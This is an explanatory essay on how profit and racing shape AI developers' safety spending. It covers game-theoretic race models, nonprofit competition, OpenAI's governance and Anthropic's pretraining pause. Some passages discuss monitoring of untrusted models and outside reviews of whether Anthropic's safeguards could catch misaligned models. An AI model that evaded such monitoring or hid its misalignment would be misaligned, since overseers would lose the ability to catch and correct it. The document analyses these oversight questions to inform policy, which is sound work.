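If developers cared only about profit, they would put most of their safety effort into work that customers notice. Published research from a few years ago fits this prediction fairly well. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful, and 24% were about understanding models' internal workings. Only 4% were about whether AI systems seek power, and none were about keeping control of a model that its developer can't trust or about the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another.

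These shares count papers rather than money, and companies have good reasons to keep some safety research secret. Priorities have also changed. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described in detail how the company monitors the work its models do internally, and OpenAI was monitoring its agents as well. Keeping control of untrusted models received much more attention once companies relied on agents, because it had become a practical problem.

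Companies' public promises fit the theory less well. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out what they will do if their models become dangerous. Most of the frameworks are about weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, the dangers customers have least reason to pay to prevent. Unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent get less attention. Some companies have acted on their frameworks by adding safeguards when they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold.

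But a company can easily make a promise that doesn't require it to give anything up. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and no standard external audits check whether companies keep them. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some much better than others. Unlike safety rules in aviation and nuclear power, the frameworks rarely specify how much risk is too much, which makes it hard to prove that a company has broken a commitment.

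METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let outsiders assess the dangers from AI agents working inside those companies. No customer needed this assessment to choose a chatbot, which suggests that developers supply some safety beyond what they can sell.

The most revealing outside check so far concerns Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe in July 2026. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the faults it knew about were unlikely to do much harm. It also argued that a severe fault affecting everything a model did was very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that if the company had missed something, its safeguards would probably still prevent a disaster.

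Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples in the unpublished version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

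The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed before publication. A company that cared only about appearances would probably not have allowed such a critical review, but to convince a sympathetic expert, Anthropic would have had to spend more on gathering evidence.

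If limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, the risk will grow as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

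## How a race to be first changes spending on safety

The developer in the last section had no rivals. In a *race*, whoever arrives first wins an extra prize, such as early customers or a lead that other companies can't close, so a developer that spends time on safety can lose the prize. In the running example, the safety measures were worth 1.92 to the developer before their cost. Suppose they also delay its release, which creates a one-in-ten chance that a faster rival takes all its sales. The expected loss is 1.96, more than the measures are worth, so the developer would skip them even if they were otherwise free.

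### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later work on AI races builds on. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

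A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers s slightly raises its chance of winning by 1/μ times the reduction, and each extra win is worth s·e to it. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe. The two effects balance when

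s = μ/(n·e),

and teams choose complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because skimping on safety seldom changes the winner when teams differ a lot in skill.

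Information about capability usually raises the chance of disaster. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, teams that know nothing about either team's capability take every precaution. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak will cut precautions for a better chance of winning. If each team also knows its rival's capability, the chance is 42%, because a leading team with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

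Adding teams can lower the risk, however, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then gamble on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

The model leaves out two things that matter for AGI. In the model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates, so the model can't show what happens as the possible catastrophe grows. The teams also choose their precautions only once, so they can't respond when a rival slows down or speeds up.

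### Speed and safety from one budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but has less to spend on speed, which lowers its chance of reaching AGI first.

If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The reasoning is similar to that of the earlier model. Each firm has more rivals to outrun, and its own precautions are less likely to determine how safe AGI is.

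A firm expects to gain from AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, AGI has a negative expected value for every firm, but they race anyway. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

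For example, suppose a firm would lose 10 in a catastrophe, and its rivals will build AGI whether or not it joins them, with a 50% risk of catastrophe either way. If it stays out, it expects to lose 5. If it joins, it has a one-in-five chance of winning a prize worth 20, which it can enjoy only if there is no catastrophe. Joining therefore raises its expected payoff from −5 to −3, so the firm is right to join, even though it would be better off if nobody built AGI.

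Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because each firm can then increase both speed and safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous if there are more firms than that.

The difference probably comes from what a firm has to lose. When AGI is worth having, a richer firm expects to gain more from the race, so it has more reason to be careful. When AGI has a negative expected value, extra resources at every firm make AGI arrive sooner, and all of them expect to lose from it. A firm then has little to protect by being careful, and its best hope is to win the race and have AGI turn out well.

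A government that limits computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous if only a few firms are racing. It would need to know whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, which is hard to tell because the critical number depends on how dangerous AGI is.

Firms in such a race can gain from a rule that slows all of them. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a company calling for regulation may not be acting for the public good, since common limits also relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions to build it.

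### The price of a month's delay

A *common rule* is a limit on development speed, or a required level of safety, that applies to every developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a common rule on speed could make.

The race in Gan's model runs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. It uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out every developer's future profits.

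A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger of the systems it already has. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so slowing down reduces the total danger.

Gan measures danger by its *hazard*, the rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not happened yet. Hazard adds up over time, and a total hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. Let h be the amount by which total hazard would fall if every developer took a month longer. A racing developer accepts the extra month only if

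h ≥ N·r + κ(N − 1)π.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| r | Cost of waiting a month, because later profits are worth less | 0.25% |
| κ | How strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize | 0.075 |
| π | The prize's share of everything the developers stand to earn | 0.5 |

With these values, the right-hand side is

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%,

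or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the developers as a group should accept the month if h is at least r, which is only 0.25%.

Under the formula, waiting a month costs a developer 0.25% of its expected profits. It also lowers the developer's chance of winning the prize by a twentieth, from 33.3% to about 31.7%. Because the prize makes up half of its expected profits, this costs it another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%.

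In return, the developer removes only its own system's third of the hazard, h/3. The other two developers also become safer, but it doesn't count their gain. So h must reach 8.25%, three times 2.75%, before the month is worthwhile. When all three slow down together, their odds of winning don't change and all three parts of the hazard fall, so the only loss is the 0.25% from waiting.

At a 75% probability of catastrophe, a hazard cut of 8.3% would lower that probability to about 73%. A racing developer would therefore refuse to wait a month even if a month's delay by everyone would lower the risk from 75% to 74%. Under a rule common to all developers, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would justify the month's delay.

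### Racing compared with a common rule

These are Gan's main results:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
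| Three developers, being early matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |

The first row is an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability. κ is the value that makes them choose that half. It implies that a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, which is plausible, but Gan did not measure it. The other rows show how the race would change if everything else in the scenario were true.

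The common rule in the second row nearly stops developers from improving their models. The race still ends within six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, whatever the developers do with it. By the end, each has about 2,900 times as much as it started with, so even 0.06% of it is more than the starting amount. But investors might not pay for that growth if the models were barely improving. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine, and it removes 28 of the 69 percentage points.

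The slow pace would maximise the developers' combined profits, so even entirely selfish companies would choose it if they could all be sure the others would comply. A developer that adopts it alone achieves much less. The pace isn't a social optimum, because Gan leaves out effects on everyone else. Counting the harm a catastrophe would do to them would favour going even more slowly, while counting the benefits to customers would favour going faster.

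With more developers, each has more rivals to beat and produces a smaller share of the total danger. A developer will wait a month only if h is at least 5.0% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. This calculation assumes that new entrants don't add to the total danger at a given speed. If each entrant adds its own danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five developers.

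Better safety research reduces risk less than it could, because racing developers use part of the gain to go faster. If safety research were 25% more productive and developers kept to their original speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing developers would devote 61% of their computing power to capability, up from 50%, and the risk would fall only to 66%.

Gan's model is about speed and keeps the safety budget fixed at 5%. If developers could choose that share too, they would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. Real developers need revenue from customers, so the model can't predict how a race would change their safety budgets.

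#### A lower starting risk

Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%, the probability the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 to misaligned AI taking over by 2100. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of the earlier 69. A racing developer will wait a month only if h is at least 1.7%, still about seven times the threshold under the common rule.

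If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the scenario. Slowing down then removes so little danger that developers would spend more than half of their computing power on capability even without a prize. The AI researchers in the survey Jones cited gave median risks of 5% or 10%, both below that threshold. Gan argues that the model's starting risk should be higher than such survey estimates because the model describes a world where developers are already going through a rapid takeoff at full speed. That is reasonable, but it means the results are relevant mainly to people who already think a fast race would be very dangerous.

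The length of the race matters less than the risk. If racing developers would take 36 months instead of 18, a shared rule extends the time to 84 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 4%. If the race is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ leads developers to spend half of their computing power on capability. If κ keeps its original value, they race at the maximum speed.

### The prize and the shared danger

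Developers in Gan's model race because arriving early makes them more likely to win the prize, and because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. The table shows the h a developer requires before it will wait a month, and the resulting risk, with and without each of these reasons.

| | Speed helps win the prize | Speed doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer ignores the danger to others | 8.3%, risk 75% | 0.75%, risk 12% |
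| Developer counts all the danger it creates | 2.75%, risk 33% | 0.25%, risk 6% |

If a policy first stopped speed from affecting the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible reduction. Making developers count all the danger would then remove the last six percentage points. In the opposite order, making developers count all the danger would cut the risk from 75% to 33%, and stopping speed from affecting the prize would provide the remaining 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, stopping speed from affecting the prize accounts for about 65% of the reduction.

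The order matters because the effects of the two reasons multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger must get three times as much safety for anything it gives up, including its chance at the prize. Neither reason alone produces a race similar to the original.

At a starting risk of 25%, removing the prize accounts for 69% of the reduction if it is done first and 20% if it is done second, an average of 44%. At that level of risk, making developers count all the danger they create would by itself do slightly more than removing the prize. So Gan's results don't support a general claim that competition for the prize is the main problem.

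### If every developer published its findings

If each developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, both reasons would disappear. The developers would effectively be working on the same system, so nobody could get ahead, and hurrying would not help anyone win the prize.

Each developer would also count the full danger in proportion to its gain, because its research would both bring the shared system closer and make that system more dangerous. A developer that contributes a third of the research changes the arrival date and the total hazard by a third as much as the whole group does. It therefore makes the same trade-off between waiting and danger as the group, and requires an h of only 0.25%. The developers would slow down to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone enforcing it.

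This works because a company has less to gain from a discovery it can't keep to itself. Economists usually count that weaker incentive to discover things against open research, but here it makes the race safer.

These conditions are hard to meet. If a company publishes six months late, it has a six-month lead, and part of the race returns. If it keeps some of its research private, it again has a reason to hurry. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which could use the published findings without publishing their own.

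Gan also defines catastrophe as developers losing control of their AI, so the model doesn't count the harm criminals could do with published findings. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its model's training data to guard against that kind of harm. Gan's result explains why secrecy makes a race worse, but it isn't a good argument for publishing everything today.

### Whether a worse catastrophe slows the race

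It seems natural that developers would become more careful if the possible catastrophe were worse. Two recent models disagree about this.

#### Tan: the danger cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players, which could be companies or countries, that are both close to launching AGI. Let V be the value of safe AGI, q the probability that it is safe, d the loss to each player in a catastrophe, and I the cost of launching. The player that launches second gets a share S of the value. The first player's expected payoff is

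(1 − S)·q·V − (1 − q)·d − I,

and the second player's is

S·q·V − (1 − q)·d.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)·d, is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. Going first is better whenever V is more than I/((1 − 2S)·q), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the winner takes the whole prize V (S = 0), AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, launching costs 10 and a catastrophe would cost each player 200. Going first is better than going second if V is above 12.5, but it is better than having no AGI only if V is above 62.5. If V is 50, the first player expects to lose 10 and the second expects to lose 40, so both race to launch even though each would be better off if neither did.

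Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the "suicide region". If d doubles to 400, the top of the range rises to 112.5 while the bottom stays at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't slow the players down, and they launch at an expected loss in more cases.

A worse potential catastrophe can even make competing developers launch sooner if each believes it is the safer one. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. It believes that launching first would reduce its expected loss by 20. That is more than the launch costs, so it would launch first even if AGI had no other value to it.

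Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. If the second player gets a quarter of the value, the players wait until V reaches 25 instead of 12.5. If the second player gets half, neither has a reason to go first.

Tan's argument depends on comparing a player's own launch with a rival's. A player that holds back can't lower the risk, because the rival will launch an equally dangerous system. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. He also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players decide whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan's argument applies once the race has begun and each player assumes its rival will keep making progress.

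Tan cites OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband its "Superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, as evidence that developers already trade safety for speed. But OpenAI has since paid for expensive monitoring and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals kept selling their models. Developers today don't behave as if coming second meant losing everything, though that could change as they get closer to AGI.

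#### Fudenberg and Koh: enough danger makes the leader stop

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon expressed support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

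Two firms can set their speed at any moment to anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than racing. There is no danger as long as safety research can handle the leading firm's system. Beyond that point, the hazard depends on how far the leader is ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by a smaller amount, β. The firms' behavior depends on the effective hazard, a single measure of the danger they would face if they raced from the point where safety has just kept up with capability.

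- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. The danger is so low that both earn more by racing than by keeping pace with safety.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either outcome can last. Both firms would prefer to keep pace with safety, but if one always races, the other does better to race too.
- Above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing can't last, because a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

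In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races could slow to the pace of safety research until the rival caught up. The firm would earn about 1.5% less this way than by racing throughout, so it keeps racing.

If the hazard is high enough, the leader benefits from the same slowdown. Until the rival catches up, neither firm is ahead of safety, so neither is in danger. That safe period is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up.

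The firms may end up unsafe even when the hazard is high. If their systems are already far more capable than safety research can handle, the leader may prefer to race forever, because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is fast and firms begin close to the safe level and care more about future profits.

#### What makes the difference

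The models differ mainly in how much danger a developer removes by waiting. In Tan's model, it removes none, because its rival launches an equally dangerous system. In Gan's, it removes one third, the share that comes from its own system. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that stays at the safe level removes all of it until its rival catches up. The more danger a developer can remove by itself, the more reason it has to slow down as the catastrophe gets worse.

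Tan also assumes that a launch is final and that the winner takes nearly everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pause, restart and respond to each other, and the firm that is behind still earns a profit.

Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit the present market better than Tan's. Several companies sell competing models, none has won outright, and each can slow down one month and speed up the next. But their model has only two firms. With several close behind, a leader that pauses gains a short period of safety before the next one passes it, and Bostrom expects the leading developer to be only a few months ahead. Tan's model would fit better if one launch could give its developer a permanent advantage. Restraint might then last for years and break down just before the most dangerous step.

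#### Hidden progress

Restraint also depends on developers knowing what their rivals are doing. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back because each would start racing if it caught the other doing so. But if a firm can work on a new AI model in secret for months, it can build a lead before its rival responds, so restraint lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. Outside evaluators such as METR can help rivals find out sooner by examining AI models that companies have not yet released.

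In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information usually makes a race more dangerous because teams choose their precautions only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only respond by cutting its own precautions further. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use the same information to reward restraint and punish cheating.

Above the upper cutoff, restraint can last no matter how long firms can hide their progress. But when progress is hidden, both firms could also end up racing at any level of danger, although Fudenberg and Koh here use a less demanding test of what can last. If a firm is level with its rival and expects the rival to race in secret whatever happens, slowing down would reduce its profits without making anyone safer, which puts it in the same position as Tan's players.

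## What one cautious developer can change

A *socially minded developer* will give up some profit to reduce the harm from AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the idea that a careful company at the front of the field could make AGI safer for everyone. Economic models differ on whether it can, mostly because they include different ways for the company to help.

### Competing with a safe product

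In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. In *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, the economist Joshua Gans asks whether OpenAI's original plan could have worked, using a model that makes conditions as favourable to it as possible. The model assumes that AGI is dangerous, that a cheap safe version is possible, and that donors will fund a nonprofit to build it without demanding the highest profit. The nonprofit wants to minimise the use of unrestricted AGI, but its sales have to cover its costs. Other companies care only about profit and can also develop AGI, at considerable expense. Gans concludes that the nonprofit fails even under these conditions.

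An example with invented numbers shows why. There are 100 possible buyers, and an extra copy of either version costs nothing to supply.

| Buyers | Number | Value of safe AGI to each | Value of unrestricted AGI to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't mind the restrictions | 75 | 10 | 10 |
| Dislike the restrictions | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Have no use for safe AGI | 5 | 0 | 20 |

A company with no competitors earns the most by selling both versions, safe AGI at 10 and unrestricted AGI at 30, for a total of 750 + 600 = 1,350. The safe version lets it serve ordinary buyers without cutting the price for those who will pay more, much as an airline sells economy seats alongside business class. So even a company with no interest in safety would sell unrestricted AGI to only 20 people. Cutting the unrestricted price to 20 would win the last five buyers, but the company would lose more on the other 20 than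 it gained.

Now suppose a nonprofit sells safe AGI for 4. The buyers who dislike restrictions now have a cheap alternative, so they will pay at most 24 for unrestricted AGI. The company earns the most, 500, by charging 20, because the last five buyers then buy unrestricted AGI too. Unrestricted AGI now has 25 users instead of 20, although the nonprofit entered the market to reduce that number. The company would also gain nothing by selling its own safe version, because the two sellers would undercut each other until neither earned anything from it.

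The nonprofit can't fix this by changing its price. If it gives safe AGI away, unrestricted AGI still has 25 users. If it charges more than 10, nobody buys from it and the company carries on as before.

#### Arriving first

The nonprofit could still succeed by keeping the company out of the market. If AGI costs more than 500 to develop, a company that arrives second can't recover its costs and won't enter. The nonprofit is then the only seller and can earn 950 by charging 95 buyers 10 each. So if development costs between 500 and 950, a nonprofit that arrives first can cover its costs and prevent the release of unrestricted AGI.

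But the company would earn 1,350 as the only seller, while the nonprofit would earn at most 950, so the company can spend more to arrive first. Gans therefore expects it to win the race. Donors willing to lose 400 could close that gap. If AGI costs less than 500, however, the company will enter the market even if the nonprofit arrives first, and the nonprofit's product will only make unrestricted AGI cheaper. A nonprofit that foresaw this would not try hard to win.

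Gans has changed his explanation of why the nonprofit fails to limit unrestricted AGI once it has a competitor. In the abstract of his 2023 working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, he writes that the nonprofit has "neither the incentive nor ability" to do so. In the journal version, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025), he writes that it can, but only at "a prohibitive financial cost". In the example, the nonprofit could take every customer from the company by paying people to use safe AGI, but it would have to pay all 100 of them 20 each, and the total of 2,000 is more than anyone could earn from selling AGI. The new explanation leaves more room for a solution, because a government can afford losses that donors can't, and Gans favours a global project run by governments.

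Gans measures harm by how much unrestricted AGI people use. This measure suits dangers such as cyberattacks, which grow with the number of people who have the tools. If a single unrestricted system could cause a catastrophe, five extra users would hardly matter, and the nonprofit could help only by keeping unrestricted AGI off the market altogether.

### Slowing down

In Gans's model, the nonprofit's AGI is safe from the start, so slowing down wouldn't make it any safer, and its rival worries only about sales. In the race models, every developer's system is dangerous and a catastrophe would ruin them all, so a developer that slows down makes its own system safer, and its rivals have their own reasons to slow down too.

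Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing itself to caution. According to UChicago Harris's summary, rivals respond by slowing down too, which makes the race safer and can leave every firm better off. A rival facing a slower competitor can put more effort into safety and still stay in contention. But rivals have to believe the commitment, because they have no reason to slow down if they expect the firm to speed up again as soon as they do.

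Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint is also easier to sustain when firms count some of the damage to society along with their own lost profits. A socially minded developer takes that damage into account.

Li Gan's model gives an idea of how much one developer could achieve. In it, one of three developers slows down for the whole race, and the other two respond in whatever way earns them the most.

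| Computing power the cautious developer spends on capability | Computing power each rival spends on capability | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three matched the cautious developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row shows the pace a common rule would set. One developer that adopts that pace alone achieves 27% of the rule's reduction in risk. Most of that reduction comes from the developer's own system. If its rivals had kept spending 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%.

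The rivals slow down because the cautious developer now has almost no chance of winning the prize. Each rival's chance rises from a third to almost half, so it would lose more in a catastrophe. But with three developers, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would earn without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In Gan's main scenario the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small slowdown doesn't affect the others' speed.

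By Gan's formulas, a developer that chooses restraint cuts its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though a catastrophe is less likely to wipe it out. A developer that cares only about profit would refuse, but a socially minded one might consider the loss well worth it, since everyone's chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25% to 43%.

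However, that comparison assumes the developer would otherwise be racing. In the same model, two developers racing run a 53% risk. If a third joins them and then almost stops, the risk is 57%, so the world is no safer than if it had stayed out. Gans and Gan therefore disagree less than they seem to. A dangerous developer can do a lot of good by slowing down, but a cautious newcomer does little good unless it changes what the others do.

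Anthropic's chief executive accepts part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a careful company has more influence if it leads the field, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### Staying cautious

All of these models assume the cautious developer's goals are fixed, but in practice the need for money can change them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by 2019 OpenAI believed it needed more capital than donors would give, so it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, with safeguards meant to keep the mission ahead of profit.

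The OpenAI board had less control than it appeared to. When it fired Altman, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the people around an AI company may threaten its mission more than traditional shareholders do. It predicts that corporate governance will keep failing to prevent "amoral drift" at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

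In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the nonprofit into a minority shareholder that would make grants for health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, forced OpenAI to accept different terms. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the proposal, describes these terms in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode from November 2025. The nonprofit appoints the company's board and received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. The mission legally comes before profit in decisions about safety and security, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of any model.

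On other matters, the nonprofit lost direct control of the company. Under the 2019 structure, only the nonprofit was to govern AGI. The company can now sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft can too, until 2032. Whitmer calls the result better than the original proposal but "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

A lot depends on the safety committee, which had four part-time members and no permanent staff when Whitmer spoke. He worried that they might lack the nerve to block a product worth billions. OpenAI has since shown that it can hold back a model by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. But that model's faults would have bothered its customers too, so cancelling it was an easier test than holding back a model that customers wanted and that endangered only other people.

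### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability work to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

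Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan uses, thinks the pause will achieve much less. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. A large training run is only one part of AI research, and the rest can continue during the pause. Anthropic's rivals did not pause.

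In Gan's main scenario, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74% if one developer reached each stage six weeks later than planned, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point if it were only 2 or 3 days late. These estimates may undervalue the delay, because Gan holds safety spending fixed, while Anthropic is also moving people into safety work. The benefit then depends on how much safer the next model turns out to be, which nobody can measure yet.

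Anthropic's second promise is to wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Even with six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

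*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei proposes for the industry, delayed it by 126. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If only Anthropic waits, the effect on the whole field should be even smaller.

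The delay is also not the kind of commitment that makes rivals slow down in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, because Anthropic chose its length and can end it at any time. When Anthropic temporarily changed its pace on earlier occasions, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic likewise believes a pause can hold only if the leading developers take part and can credibly show that they have slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

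Lifland goes further and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei estimates that the best American models are only 6 to 12 months ahead of China's, so a slowdown that long would require an international agreement.

### Changing what other developers do

Amodei's case for Anthropic rests on its influence over the rest of the industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can copy, makes responsible practices an advantage in hiring, and gives the public information about risks. The models leave out nearly all of these effects.

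Sharing research could do more good than competing, even by Gans's reasoning. In the earlier example, a company that doesn't know how to make a safe version earns the most by selling unrestricted AGI to all 100 buyers for 10 each. If a nonprofit publishes a method, the company will sell both versions, because its earnings rise from 1,000 to 1,350. Unrestricted AGI then has 20 users instead of 100. Gans mentions this possibility but expects it to make safe products only "a little easier" to supply. The benefit is large in the example because most buyers don't mind the restrictions. In a race, developers would offset part of this benefit by going faster, as they do in Gans's model.

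The evidence that one company can change an industry's norms is weaker. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for researchers, but he has an interest in believing it. The spread of safety frameworks is easier to check. Anthropic published one of the first in 2023, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. By then governments were asking for them too, so Anthropic's example can't explain all of the spread.

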